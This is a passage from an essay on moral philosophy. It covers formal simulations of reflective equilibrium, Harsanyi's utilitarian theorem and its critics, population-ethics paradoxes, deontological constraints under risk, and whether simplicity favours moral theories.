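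At the weights they used, she first adopts s2 and s3 as her theory, for a Z of 0.970. Next she reverses s4 to match it, which raises Z to 0.987. She then drops s3 as a principle, because the gain in simplicity now outweighs leaving one commitment unexplained (0.991). Finally, she drops s3 as a commitment too, since nothing in her theory supports it any longer, and stops there, though this raises Z only to 0.992. She began with five mutually consistent beliefs and has given up two of them for a simpler theory.

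### What counts as one principle

The measure of systematicity is crude. Any theory with a single principle gets a perfect score, even if almost nothing follows from it. In case C, she could use "and" to join s3 through s7 into one sentence and call it one principle. If the pool contained that sentence, she could keep all her initial commitments and score a perfect 1 whatever the weights.

Beisbart and colleagues point out that the pool need not contain such conjunctions, and suggest leaving out overly complicated principles. This blocks the trick, but someone must then decide, before reflection starts, which sentences are simple enough to be principles. In ethics, what counts as simple enough is often part of the dispute. "Maximize well-being" looks like one principle until someone asks what well-being consists of, and a Rossian could state a whole list of duties in one sentence.

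The model also treats all commitments as equally strong. Giving up a hunch counts against a position as much as giving up the conviction that the surgeon in Transplant may not operate. Beisbart and colleagues say they could easily add strengths but left them out to keep the model simple. This matters for the conflict between theories and cases, because people who resist utilitarianism usually rely on a few judgments they hold very firmly. Without strengths, the model also can't represent partial doubt. If a person came to accept Singer's evolutionary explanation of her reaction to Footbridge, she might trust the reaction less, but in the model she can only accept the verdict, reject it or have no view.

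The model represents narrow equilibrium, since it includes only commitments and a theory. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that some of the arguments connecting the sentences could depend on background theories. For example, a theory of action might link a principle about killing to a verdict on Switch. Background theories could then constrain the result, but the person could not revise them during the process. Daniels's independence constraint would still have no role, because the model does not include her reasons for accepting a background theory.

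### What the simulations found

Beisbart and colleagues tested how often the step-by-step process finds the best position by running it from 500 random sets of initial commitments, using the seven sentences of case C and their original weights. In 95 percent of the runs it ended at a global optimum, and 75 percent of those optima were full equilibria, so about 71 percent of all runs ended in full equilibrium. They then took four fixed sets of initial commitments and varied the weights at random, again 500 times. This time 88 percent of the runs reached a global optimum, and 65 percent of those optima were full equilibria, so about 57 percent of all runs ended in full equilibrium.

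An idealized thinker could compare every possible position, so she would never get stuck short of the global optimum. But she would still face the other kind of failure, where the global optimum is not a full equilibrium. In that case, even with unlimited time, she would have some verdicts that her principles did not explain, because removing the mismatch would make her position worse on the other measures by more than it improved the fit.

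These percentages come from a tiny example and do not carry over reliably to other settings. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the original model and three variants under a much wider range of conditions. They found that the results depended heavily on details such as the weights and the size of the pool, and drew no general conclusion about which variant performs best. Because the original measure of systematicity has shortcomings, they also discussed alternatives to it.

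Simulations have also addressed Brandt's complaint that reflective equilibrium only reshuffles a person's prejudices. Freivogel, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, compared the model with two deliberately conservative procedures across 11,250 setups. One finds the smallest set of principles that implies the initial commitments. The other keeps the initial commitments if they are consistent and otherwise drops one at random. For some weights, the model did significantly better than these procedures at moving away from the starting point, removing inconsistencies and simplifying the theory. These weights generally put a lot of emphasis on account and systematicity.

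Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium is not too conservative, and that stressing theoretical virtues may help answer the objection that it is. But a critic who thinks that firm intuitions deserve more protection will be unimpressed, because the method avoids conservatism in this case by giving those intuitions little weight. For the same reason, the result is not independent evidence that reflection favors systematic theories. In the dissertation *Virtuously Circular*, Freivogel (2023) proposes that people should select and weight the theoretical virtues to suit the aims of their inquiry. People who disagree about those aims will also disagree about the weights, and there is also dispute over who may set them.

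### When there is more than one best position

Even with fixed weights, more than one outcome can be possible. Case C is symmetrical, so at the original weights a theory consisting of s2 alone scores exactly as well as s1 alone. The program breaks such ties at random, so in the process described above the person could equally well have begun with s1 and s7 instead of s2 and s3. If she begins with s1 and s7, she ends with s1 and keeps s3, s4 and s5. If she begins with s2 and s3, she ends with s2 and keeps s5, s6 and s7. The two end positions contradict each other about s4 and s6 and have only s5 in common.

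There is no single answer to what this person would believe after ideal reflection. More time or better reasoning would not settle the matter, because both positions are optimal. She might accept only what they have in common, but in this example that would leave her with one belief and no theory. She might instead pick one and regard the other as equally justified. In that case, her accepting a theory under ideal conditions would not show that its rival is wrong.

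Freivogel tested how common this is in 13,000 randomly generated sets of seven sentences, with two random starting positions for each. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) summarize the results in their introduction to a *Synthese* collection on reflective equilibrium. A given set of starting commitments usually leads to only one possible end position. Two people who start with different commitments reach the same position much less often, but the process brings them closer together and makes them much less likely to contradict each other. It also rules out most positions, which counts against the charge that reflective equilibrium can justify anything.

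In these simulations, all the agents used the same weights, which Freivogel chose because they often led to full equilibria. In real disputes, people may disagree about the weights as well as about cases. People like Huemer and Chappell would therefore probably converge less than the simulated agents did.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, are more pessimistic. They simulated ten people who consider cases one at a time. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features, and a principle consists of a central case plus a limit on how many features of other cases may differ from it. Suppose a person's central case is YYYN and her limit is one feature. She then considers NYYY, which differs in two features but which she feels the principle should cover. She can cover it with a minimal change to her central case, either to YYYY or to NYYN, but only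 YYYY would also cover YYNY. Two people who start with the same principle and the same intuition can thus disagree about the next case. They could also diverge if one of them suppresses the intuition, loosens the limit or postpones the case.

When the ten people began with different principles, they ended with almost as many equilibria as people. They agreed more when they shared a starting principle, considered the cases in the same order, or resolved conflicts in the same way, but even then agreement was not guaranteed. More intuitions about cases generally led to more disagreement, because each conflict between an intuition and a principle gave people another chance to choose differently.

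Part of this disagreement may come from a rule in the simulation that people never reconsider a case once they have classified it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter adopted the rule to ensure that everyone reached an equilibrium. But an idealized thinker could ask whether she would have judged an early case differently if she had met it later. That might remove some of the effects of order, though it would not tell her which of two equally small changes to make.

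In a later model, which Brun, Betz and Beisbart describe, Baumgaertner and Lassiter let people share their classifications, which then serve as precedents for others. The more connections a group has, the more likely its members are to settle on the same principle. This could explain why philosophers trained together often agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because a group can converge on a mistaken precedent in the same way.

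In his contribution to the collection, Tersman argues that a person should not count a judgment as considered, or use it as a starting point, if equally competent people disagree with her about it. In the trolley cases, this rule could exclude the verdict on Footbridge, making it easier to accept a theory that requires pushing. But it would also exclude the utilitarian's conviction that only well-being matters, since many competent people reject it. Tersman acknowledges that with fewer starting judgments, several theories are more likely to fit equally well.

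People can also agree on a conclusion without sharing a theory. Richard Lohse adapted the model to study what Rawls called an *overlapping consensus*, in which citizens with different moral doctrines accept the same conception of justice. He found that such agreement is more likely when more of the doctrines imply the conception. Two idealized thinkers could likewise both condemn the surgeon but disagree about why he is wrong, as long as neither had become a utilitarian.

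### Probabilities instead of weights

Finnur Dellsén, another contributor to the collection, gives an account of reflective equilibrium that assigns no weights to simplicity or faithfulness. He starts from a person's *credences*, her degrees of confidence in claims on a scale from 0 to 1. In equilibrium, her credences obey the laws of probability, and everything she accepts follows from the *comprehensive theory* that those credences support most strongly. A theory is comprehensive if it answers every question salient in the context. Dellsén describes only this end state, not how to reach it.

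The credences replace the weights. A firm judgment about the surgeon counts for more than a hunch because the person reflecting is more confident in it. A simple theory has an advantage only if she considers it more probable, so her preference for simplicity depends on whether simplicity is evidence of truth.

But Dellsén's approach can favor theory over a judgment about a case. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 in a fully worked-out version of utilitarianism on which the surgeon should operate. She divides the remaining 0.6 equally among six versions of Rossian pluralism, which all forbid the operation but balance duties differently in other cases. Utilitarianism is then the most probable comprehensive theory, at 0.4 against 0.1 for each rival. On Dellsén's approach, she therefore accepts that the surgeon should operate, although she is 60 percent confident that he should not.

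She accepts utilitarianism here because its probability is concentrated in one version, while pluralism's is spread over six. A view that leaves the balance of duties to judgment will tend to have many versions, so the requirement to accept a single comprehensive theory can work against it. But utilitarians also disagree among themselves, for instance about what well-being is. If that question were salient too, and her 0.4 credence in utilitarianism were split equally among five versions, each would get only 0.08. Each of the six versions of pluralism would then be more probable, provided the new question did not divide them as well. She would therefore accept that the surgeon must not operate, though her confidence that he must not would still be 60 percent.

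## Do consistency requirements lead to utilitarianism?

Reflective equilibrium asks a person to make her moral views consistent. Some utilitarians think this requirement already favors their theory. Their best evidence is a mathematical proof in Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, which argued that a moral ranking must be based on a sum of individual utilities if it meets the usual standards of rational choice and respects unanimous preferences. *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes from similar premises that ethics ought to take a utilitarian form. If that is right, condemning the surgeon in Transplant may be an error of reasoning that idealized reflection would correct.

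### Three kinds of consistency

Beliefs are logically consistent if they can all be true together. The common verdicts on the trolley cases are consistent, because it can be true at once that the bystander may divert the trolley, that nobody may push the man, and that the surgeon may not operate.

Treating like cases alike is a stronger demand. It allows a person to judge two cases differently only if the cases differ in a relevant way, so she cannot condemn the surgeon and excuse her brother for the same operation. But this leaves open which differences are relevant. She can point to the difference between killing and letting die, or to the young man's refusal. A utilitarian who thinks these differences don't matter disagrees with her morally but has not shown that she is inconsistent.

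Coherence of preferences concerns how a person ranks options, including gambles. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, rests on four axioms, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, set out roughly as follows:

- Completeness: of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
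- Independence: if X is better than Y, then a chance of X and otherwise Z is better than the same chance of Y and otherwise Z.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

Someone who satisfies these axioms ranks gambles as if she gave each outcome a number, its *utility*, and compared the gambles' average utilities, weighted by probability. If she is indifferent between a strawberry and an even chance of a banana or a coconut, the strawberry's utility is halfway between the banana's and the coconut's.

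### Money pumps

The usual argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can end up paying for nothing. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) illustrates this with an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, and he prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because he would give up $500 for a better title. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the title. The dean charges him $20 to exchange the full professorship for the assistant one, $20 to exchange that for the associate one, and $20 to get the full professorship back. He now has the contract he started with and is $60 poorer.

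The main reply is that he could have looked ahead. If he knew about all three offers, he would realize that accepting the associate professorship would lead him to pay once more and end up as a full professor. He prefers the assistant professorship to that outcome, so he would make the first exchange and stop. Idealized thinkers have this kind of foresight, so the simple money pump does not work on them.

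A different sequence of offers does lead the academic to pay. The dean first offers to let him keep the full professorship permanently for $20. If he declines, the dean will offer him the associate professorship, and if he declines that too, the assistant professorship. The academic knows that he would accept the last offer, because he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. Declining the associate professorship would therefore make him an assistant professor, and he prefers being an associate professor, so he would accept the second offer. Declining the first offer would then make him an associate professor, and he would rather pay $20 to remain a full professor. So he pays, although he could have kept the full professorship for free by declining all three offers.

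He could escape by resolving to decline every offer and sticking to that plan. The argument's assumption that rational choice depends only on what can still happen rules this out. He might also say that paying for something he could have had for free is a worse outcome than simply having $20 less, and rank it below the associate professorship. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that if people could distinguish outcomes however they liked, no pattern of choices would ever count as irrational. The book therefore treats two outcomes as different only if a rational person need not be indifferent between them. This restriction matters a great deal in ethics, where people disagree about which differences it is reasonable to care about.

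Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the academic must give up one of his three preferences, not which one. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, adds that the classic version covers only cycles of strict preference. It does not apply to someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z but is indifferent between X and Z, even though she also violates transitivity.

### Harsanyi's theorem

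Harsanyi's aggregation theorem applies the four axioms to morality. Its first premise is that each individual's ranking of prospects, by how good they are for that individual, satisfies the axioms. The second is that the moral ranking, which we can think of as the preferences of an impartial observer, also satisfies them. The last is that the moral ranking satisfies *ex ante Pareto*: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally, and if it is also better for someone, it is morally better. "Ex ante" means that we judge prospects before the uncertainty is resolved.

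It follows that the moral value of an outcome is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

W = w<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>u<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>u<sub>n</sub>

Here u<sub>1</sub> is the first person's utility, w<sub>1</sub> is the positive weight it receives, and so on.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with two people, Ann and Bob. Suppose each has a utility scale that runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. A policy would give Ann 0.6 and Bob 0.8. The example compares two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads brings the policy and tails leaves both people at 0. In the second, heads gives Ann 0.6 and Bob 0, while tails gives Ann 0 and Bob 0.8. In both gambles, Ann has an even chance of getting 0.6 or 0, and Bob has an even chance of getting 0.8 or 0. The gambles are equally good for each person, so by ex ante Pareto they are equally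 good morally.

Because the moral ranking also satisfies the axioms, the value of each gamble is the average value of its two outcomes. If we set the value of leaving both people at 0 to zero, the two averages are equal only if the value of the policy is the value of Ann's benefit alone plus the value of Bob's benefit alone. When only Ann is affected, the moral ranking must match hers. Her 0.6 is as good for her as a 60 percent chance of her best outcome, so its moral value is 0.6 times her weight, which is the value of giving her that best outcome while Bob has his worst. If she and Bob each have a weight of 0.5, the policy is worth 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

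Harsanyi suggested in a note that anyone who distrusts people's actual preferences could apply the theorem to the preferences they would have with perfect information, "acting with perfect logic and care." But idealizing the preferences does not make their weights equal. The theorem's premises allow a weight of 0.9 for Ann's preferences and 0.1 for Bob's, so an aristocrat who counts nobles nine times as much as peasants can be coherent.

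To get equal weights, we need to compare how well off different people are and assume a principle of impartiality. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk assume that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. With this assumption added, they show that everyone's well-being can be measured on the same utility scale and added up. Harsanyi's other main theorem gets impartiality from his version of the veil of ignorance instead. In both cases, impartiality is a moral premise that does not follow from consistency requirements. Few deontologists would object to it, so most of the dispute concerns the other premises.

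### Fairness and equality

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the theorem leaves no room for fair chances. Suppose Ann and Bob need a kidney equally badly, and only one is available. Giving it to Ann is just as good as giving it to Bob. The axioms then imply that tossing a coin is just as good as giving it to Ann, since the toss leads to one of two equally good outcomes. But many people think the coin toss is better, because it gives Bob a chance.

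The philosopher John Broome replied that the outcomes are not the same. If Bob loses a coin toss, he has had a fair chance, but if the doctor gives the kidney to Ann without a toss, the doctor has treated Bob unfairly. Once the descriptions of the outcomes include this unfairness, the coin toss leads to better outcomes, and preferring it violates no axiom. Unfair treatment may also make Bob worse off, in which case utilitarians can count it too.

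Broome's reply is convincing because it is reasonable to care about unfairness, but we need a moral judgment to know that. The reply saves the axioms by using our convictions about fairness to decide which outcomes are different, and other convictions could be used the same way. It also complicates the proof, which assumes that any outcome for Ann can be combined with any outcome for Bob and with any probability, because losing a fair coin toss cannot be combined with having had no chance at all.

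Other critics reject ex ante Pareto. Suppose a fair coin decides how two people's lives will go. In the first gamble, both get a wonderful life on heads and a terrible one on tails. In the second, one gets a wonderful life and the other a terrible one, and the coin decides who gets which. Both gambles are equally good for each person, so ex ante Pareto makes them equally good morally. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself will prefer the first, which always leaves the two equally well off, and this preference does not violate any of the four axioms. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that people who value equality in this way have a principled reason to reject the premise.

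She also reports an objection from Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who argue that people's factual beliefs do not deserve the same deference as their tastes. If everyone favors a prospect only because they are misinformed, their agreement is a poor reason to choose it. Idealization avoids this objection because fully informed people make no factual mistakes, but the egalitarian's objection remains, since the egalitarian can agree with Ann and Bob about all the facts and probabilities.

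### Do the utilities measure well-being?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different problem. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem are numbers derived from how prospects rank. These numbers put outcomes in the same order as well-being does, but the differences between them may not be proportional to the differences in well-being.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example in which utility is the square root of well-being. If two people each have 5 units of well-being, the sum of their utilities is √5 + √5, or about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other has 0, the sum is √10 + 0, or about 3.2. Total well-being is 10 in both cases, so a utilitarian would call them equally good, but the sum of utilities is higher when well-being is equal. This view is *prioritarianism*, on which benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse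 off, and it satisfies every premise of the theorem.

To get utilitarianism, we must also assume that one prospect is better for someone than another exactly when its expected well-being is higher. Broome calls this Bernoulli's hypothesis and finds it implausible at first sight. It implies that a certain 5 units of well-being is no better for a person than an even chance of 10 or 0. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defense. The theorem and the principle of impartiality together imply that the same attitude to risk is correct for everyone, and risk neutrality stands out because it is symmetrical. This symmetry may be a reason to favor neutrality, but the argument appeals to something like simplicity, and a cautious attitude to risk can be just as coherent.

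Greaves defends Harsanyi by denying that Sen and Weymark have identified a real gap. She argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning. People could say that one life was better than another, but there was no single fact about how much better. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that she compares this to asking whether one box is twice the size of another, when "size" could mean height or volume. On her view, the dispute is "a semantic storm in a teacup" because Harsanyi was free to make "well-being" precise by using the theorem's utilities.

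If Greaves is right, Harsanyi's conclusion deserves to be called utilitarianism, but the label is then less specific than we might have expected. A cautious person and a risk-neutral person could both count as utilitarians while disagreeing about how much to sacrifice for the worst-off, because each would measure well-being by their own ranking of gambles. We still have to decide how much risk is worth taking before we can use the theorem to weigh a large benefit to Ann against a small one to Bob.

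### Adding people

Greaves notes that the theorem also assumes a fixed population. Harsanyi described his result as both a sum and a mean, which makes no difference if the number of people stays the same. When the number can change, the two can rank populations in opposite ways, and coherence becomes much harder to achieve.

Derek Parfit's *mere addition paradox* shows why. Suppose population A consists of 100 people with a welfare of 10 each, where anything above 0 is a life worth living. A+ consists of the same 100 people at 10 and another 100 at 4. B consists of 200 people at 8. Many people accept three judgments:

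- A+ is not worse than A, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living, and nobody is harmed.
- B is better than A+, because it has the same number of people, more total welfare and no inequality.
- B is worse than A, because everyone in A has a better life.

These judgments cannot all be true if "better than" is transitive. If A is better than B and B is better than A+, then A is better than A+, which contradicts the first judgment.

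If we give up the third judgment and accept that B is better than A, we can repeat the process. Each round doubles the population by adding people at 40 percent of the existing people's welfare, then brings everyone to 80 percent of the level those existing people had at the start of that round. After ten rounds, there are about 102,000 people with a welfare of just over 1. After twenty, there are about 105 million at 0.12. Each step seems an improvement, or at least no loss, but we end up with what Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*, that for any population of excellent lives, there is a better one made up of many more lives barely worth living.

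Theories avoid the contradiction in different ways. The table compares three ways of scoring the populations. The last column subtracts a critical level of 7 from each person's welfare, so lives below that level lower a population's score.

| Population | Total | Average | Sum relative to a critical level of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 10 | 300 |
| A+ | 1,400 | 7 | 0 |
| B | 1,600 | 8 | 200 |

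Totalists rank B first and accept the repugnant conclusion. Some argue that we find it repugnant only because we cannot imagine such large numbers. Averagists and critical-level theorists rank A first and deny that mere addition is harmless, but both have to accept other strange results. For averagists, if everyone has a terrible life at −10, adding people at −9 makes things better because it raises the average. For critical-level theorists who set the level at 7, adding ten people in agony at −10 is better than adding 100 people at 4, because it lowers the score by 170 rather than 300.

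Others say that A and A+ cannot be ranked, an option Parfit came to explore. They must give up completeness, as defenders of Ross's unranked duties may also have to. They can then deny that B is better than A, but they still cannot say that B is worse, because then A would be better than A+.

Larry Temkin questions transitivity, arguing that what matters in a comparison can depend on which options we are comparing. When we compare A+ with A, it matters that the extra people harm nobody by existing. That fact is not relevant in the same way when we compare B with A. On this view, all three judgments could be true. If someone thinks that A+ is better than A, her preferences form a cycle, and the dean could exploit her. If she thinks they are equally good, Mongin's point applies and the classic money pump does not work against her. Gustafsson extended the money pump in 2010 by replacing the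 three options with lotteries and adding a dominance principle, which Temkin's supporters could perhaps reject.

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius showed that the difficulty extends beyond Parfit's example. In a series of impossibility theorems, he proved that no transitive ranking of populations satisfies every condition on certain short lists, though each condition seems hard to deny. One condition is that if everyone in a perfectly equal population is better off than everyone in another population of the same size, the first is better. Others rule out versions of the repugnant conclusion and of the preference for adding people in agony. An idealized thinker would know these proofs and would have to reject at least one of the conditions. The proofs do not determine which, and totalism is only one of the coherent positions she could adopt.

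### Rights and constraints

Deontologists can coherently forbid killing one person even to prevent several killings, because a ranking of outcomes can take into account who does the killing. Critics often call this position incoherent on the grounds that if killing is so bad, we should want less of it. But for the surgeon, an outcome in which he kills the young man can rank below one in which five patients die and he has killed nobody. He can then refuse to kill and still always choose the outcome that ranks highest for him.

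Philosophers such as James Dreier and Douglas Portmore call this *consequentializing* a theory. They take whatever the theory treats as morally relevant, build it into the ranking of outcomes, and let each agent choose the best outcome. The ranking may have to be detailed. For example, Thomson's surgeon has poisoned his five patients and now repents. If his ranking only favored outcomes in which he kills fewer people, it would require him to operate. To forbid operating, the ranking has to give special weight to what he does now. Such rankings look contrived, but they can satisfy all four axioms, so coherence alone does not rule out constraints.

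Absolutist moral constraints are hard to apply to risky acts. An absolutist holds that killing an innocent person is never justified, however many lives it would save. Almost every act carries some risk of killing someone, so she must say how much risk is acceptable. Suppose she forbids any act with more than a 1 percent chance of killing. She then permits two separate acts with a 0.6 percent chance each, but together they carry a risk of about 1.2 percent, which she would forbid if they counted as a single act. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith made this objection in 2006. The absolutist can avoid it by forbidding all risk, but that would rule out almost all driving. Absolutism also violates continuity, since on this view no chance of killing is small enough to be worth taking for an ordinary benefit. However, continuity is the one axiom for which *Money-Pump Arguments* offers only something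 close to a money-pump argument.

A moderate deontologist can give the wrong great but finite weight. Suppose she holds that using someone's body without consent is as bad as 100 deaths. Then the surgeon may not operate to save five people, but he may to save 101, and a 1 percent risk of such a wrong counts as much as one death. She handles risk as coherently as a utilitarian does, but she still has to decide whether small benefits add up. If enough cured headaches are worth more than 100 lives, the surgeon could kill the young man to cure them. If no number of cured headaches is worth that much, she has to say where the adding stops, even though a slightly smaller harm to many more people often seems worse than a larger harm to a few. A long enough chain of such judgments leads from death to headaches. To break it, she has to reject either one of the judgments or, as Temkin suggests, the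 assumption that "worse than" is transitive. A utilitarian accepts the whole chain, including its conclusion that enough headaches are worse than a death.

Constraints conflict most sharply with Harsanyi's premises in Caspar Hare's suitcase case, where someone is in a suitcase on a footbridge and nobody knows who. Toppling the suitcase improves everyone's chances, so ex ante Pareto favors it. A deontologist who still refuses is coherent but rejects Pareto. If she agrees, she satisfies Pareto but seems to violate independence because, whoever is inside, she would refuse to push that person if she knew who it was. She would then have a reason not to look inside, because looking would stop her from doing what is best for everyone.

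She can use Broome's strategy and say that a push the victim would have agreed to in ignorance is a different act from one he knowingly refuses. If it is reasonable to care about that difference, her preferences may satisfy the axioms after all. A utilitarian will answer that the difference does not matter, since the same person dies either way. They are then arguing about the moral importance of consent, which the axioms cannot settle.

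### Which premises are utilitarian

The four axioms do not mention well-being. Someone who ranked outcomes only by the number of promises kept, and gambles by the expected number, would satisfy all of them. The premise of ex ante Pareto excludes her. It implies that if two outcomes are equally good for everyone, they are equally good morally, so a broken deathbed promise that makes nobody worse off cannot make the world worse. That is already much of what utilitarians believe and their critics deny. The theorem also requires impartiality to make people count equally, and risk neutrality to turn a sum of utilities into a sum of well-being. Even then, it ranks only outcomes. To conclude that the surgeon must operate, we also need the claim that people should always bring about the best outcome, judged from a point of view that everyone shares.

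Harsanyi's argument is still serious, because ex ante Pareto is attractive in its own right. It is hard to tell six people in suitcases that morality forbids what gives each of them the best chance of survival. Someone who finds this principle more convincing than her verdict on the surgeon has a good reason to move toward utilitarianism, and the theorem shows how far the principle would take her. But she would be trusting a general moral conviction over a particular one, and someone who trusted the verdict more could be just as consistent.

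## Is a simpler moral theory more likely to be true?

Many different moral views are consistent, so people who favor systematic theories often appeal to simplicity as well. In the formal model, a person can give simplicity any weight she likes, but if she wants her theory to be true, she needs a reason to think that simple theories are more probable. Philosophers often point out that scientists regularly prefer simple theories. Whether this helps in ethics depends on in what way a moral theory is simple and on why simplicity matters in science.

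### Principles, concepts and entities

*Theoretical virtues* are features that people count in a theory's favor, such as simplicity, consistency, scope and explanatory depth. Zhao, in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, calls a moral theory simple if it has few basic principles and few basic moral concepts. It has explanatory depth if its principles are far enough removed from verdicts about cases to help us understand those verdicts. A theory's scope is the range of cases it gives verdicts on, and its unification is the degree to which it derives seemingly unrelated verdicts from the same principle.

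A theory can have some of these virtues without the others. "Surgeons may not kill patients for their organs" is a single principle, but it covers very little and hardly explains the verdict on Transplant. Scanlon's contractualism also has a single principle, that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. But it covers only what people owe to each other, while utilitarianism is meant to cover all of morality.

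A moral theory with few principles can still use many concepts. "Do whatever best combines kindness, fairness and loyalty" is one principle with at least three moral concepts. Conversely, a theory with a separate rule for each number of lives at stake would have many principles but might need only the concepts of killing and saving.

Philosophers also call a theory more *ontologically parsimonious* if it posits the existence of fewer things. Nolan (1997) argues in *Quantitative parsimony* that scientists should try to posit both fewer kinds of thing and fewer things of each kind. This sort of parsimony hardly matters in disputes about right and wrong. Utilitarians and Rossians, for example, believe in the same people, pleasures and promises, but disagree about which of them matter and how.

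Chappell (2021), in *Parsimony in Theories of Welfare*, makes this point about what is good for people. Hedonists think only pleasure is good for people, while pluralists add things like knowledge and friendship. Hedonism looks simpler, but nobody thinks hedonists should expect the world to contain fewer pleasures just because it would then contain fewer valuable things. Pluralists can say that everyone in the debate already accepts the property of being good for someone, and that applying it to several kinds of thing rather than one adds nothing to what exists.

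A commenter replied that the real worry is about explanation. If friendship, achievement and pleasure all make a life go better, a pluralist may have to accept without explanation that each of them does, and that nothing else does. Someone who thinks these things are good for us because we want them can explain all of them. Chappell agreed that this made more sense of the objection. But according to another comment, a desire theory can match the pluralist's list only by appealing to what people would want under ideal conditions. It then has to explain why those conditions matter rather than others, which may be just as hard. So the best case for a simple moral theory is that it leaves fewer basic facts unexplained, provided that it doesn't just put other unexplained facts in their place.

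### Why simplicity counts in science

Suppose a scientist has measured two quantities, x and y. In *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, Huemer (2009) compares the hypothesis that their relationship is a straight line, y = A + Bx, with the hypothesis that it is a parabola, y = A + Bx + Cx². The parabola has an extra *parameter*, a number the scientist can adjust to fit the data. Some parabola passes through or very close to any three points, but three points rarely lie on a line. If they do, the linear hypothesis has passed a test it could easily have failed, unlike the parabolic one.

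Suppose a simple theory allows two equally likely results, and a complex theory allows four equally likely results, including those two. Each shared result has a probability of 1/2 on the simple theory and 1/4 on the complex one, so observing either favors the simple theory by a factor of two. Huemer calls this the likelihood account and thinks it is the most promising explanation of why simplicity counts in a theory's favor.

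Another reason to prefer simple curves is that measurements contain random errors, or *noise*. If the true relationship is a line, the points will scatter around it. A curve with many parameters will bend to follow the scatter, which statisticians call *overfitting*. The curve will fit the existing points better than the line does but will usually predict new ones worse.

Neither reason applies everywhere. In one of Huemer's examples, your computer and your lamp go off at the same moment. A power failure is a better explanation than a computer crash and a burned-out bulb, because two separate failures would be unlikely to coincide. But if you leave both on, go away for six months and find them off when you return, two separate failures become the better explanation, because they had six months to happen, whereas a power failure would have to be under way just as you got home. The power failure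 is still the simpler hypothesis, but its simplicity no longer counts in its favor. Roche (2018), in *The Perils of Parsimony*, goes further and denies the general claim that a more parsimonious theory is more probable, other things being equal.

### Moral judgments as data

In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers applies the worry about overfitting to ethics. Powers describes moral philosophers as building models that predict, from a description of a case, whether an act is right or wrong. Their data are judgments about cases, such as that the surgeon in Transplant may not operate. When a model gives the wrong verdict, they usually add a condition and try again. Powers counts 25 trolley cases in the index of one book by the philosopher Frances Kamm. In one of Kamm's cases, a trolley and a tractor are both heading toward the five people. Diverting the trolley kills one person, whose body stops the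 tractor. In a variation, the diverted trolley presses a switch that stops the tractor instead. A principle revised to fit every such case may fit errors in people's reactions.

Akaike's information criterion, named after the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, is a standard way to balance fit against complexity:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, and L is the probability of the data at the best-fitting parameter values. A lower score is better. Each additional parameter adds 2 to the score, so it lowers the score overall only if the improved fit subtracts more than 2.

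The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose a moral theory with one parameter fits 80 of a person's 100 judgments about cases, and a theory with five parameters fits 90. If each judgment agrees with the simple theory with probability 0.8, independently of the others, then L = 0.8<sup>80</sup> × 0.2<sup>20</sup>. For the complex theory, L = 0.9<sup>90</sup> × 0.1<sup>10</sup>. The table also covers the case where, because of shared influences, the 100 judgments contain only as much information as 20 independent ones, with the same rates of fit.

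| Independent judgments | Parameters | Judgments fitted | −2 ln L | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 80 | 100.1 | 102.1 |
| 100 | 5 | 90 | 65.0 | **75.0** |
| 20 | 1 | 16 | 20.0 | **22.0** |
| 20 | 5 | 18 | 13.0 | 23.0 |

At these rates of fit, the complex theory comes out ahead once there are about 23 independent judgments. It is far ahead with 100 and slightly behind with 20. The result therefore depends on how many of a person's judgments are independent evidence, which was also the question raised by Huemer's many counterexamples to utilitarianism.

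The example assumes that we can count a moral theory's parameters, which is no easier than counting its principles. Like the formal model, it also treats firm convictions and hunches alike. And nobody knows how many independent judgments a real person has.

A more serious limitation is that AIC estimates how well a theory would predict further judgments from the same source. If the source is biased, a theory that includes the bias will predict those judgments better. Powers's main example of overfitting is Kant, who held that we must treat every person as an end and never merely as a means, but also accepted the superiority of husbands over wives. Powers calls this an ad hoc parameter, added to make a principle of equal respect fit the prejudices of the time. Yet adding it could improve the theory's AIC score. Suppose the principle alone has one parameter and fits 80 of 100 judgments from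 that period, and the exception for husbands adds one parameter and brings the total to 90. AIC then improves from about 102 to 69, where lower is better. With only 20 independent judgments in the same proportions, it still improves from 22 to 17.

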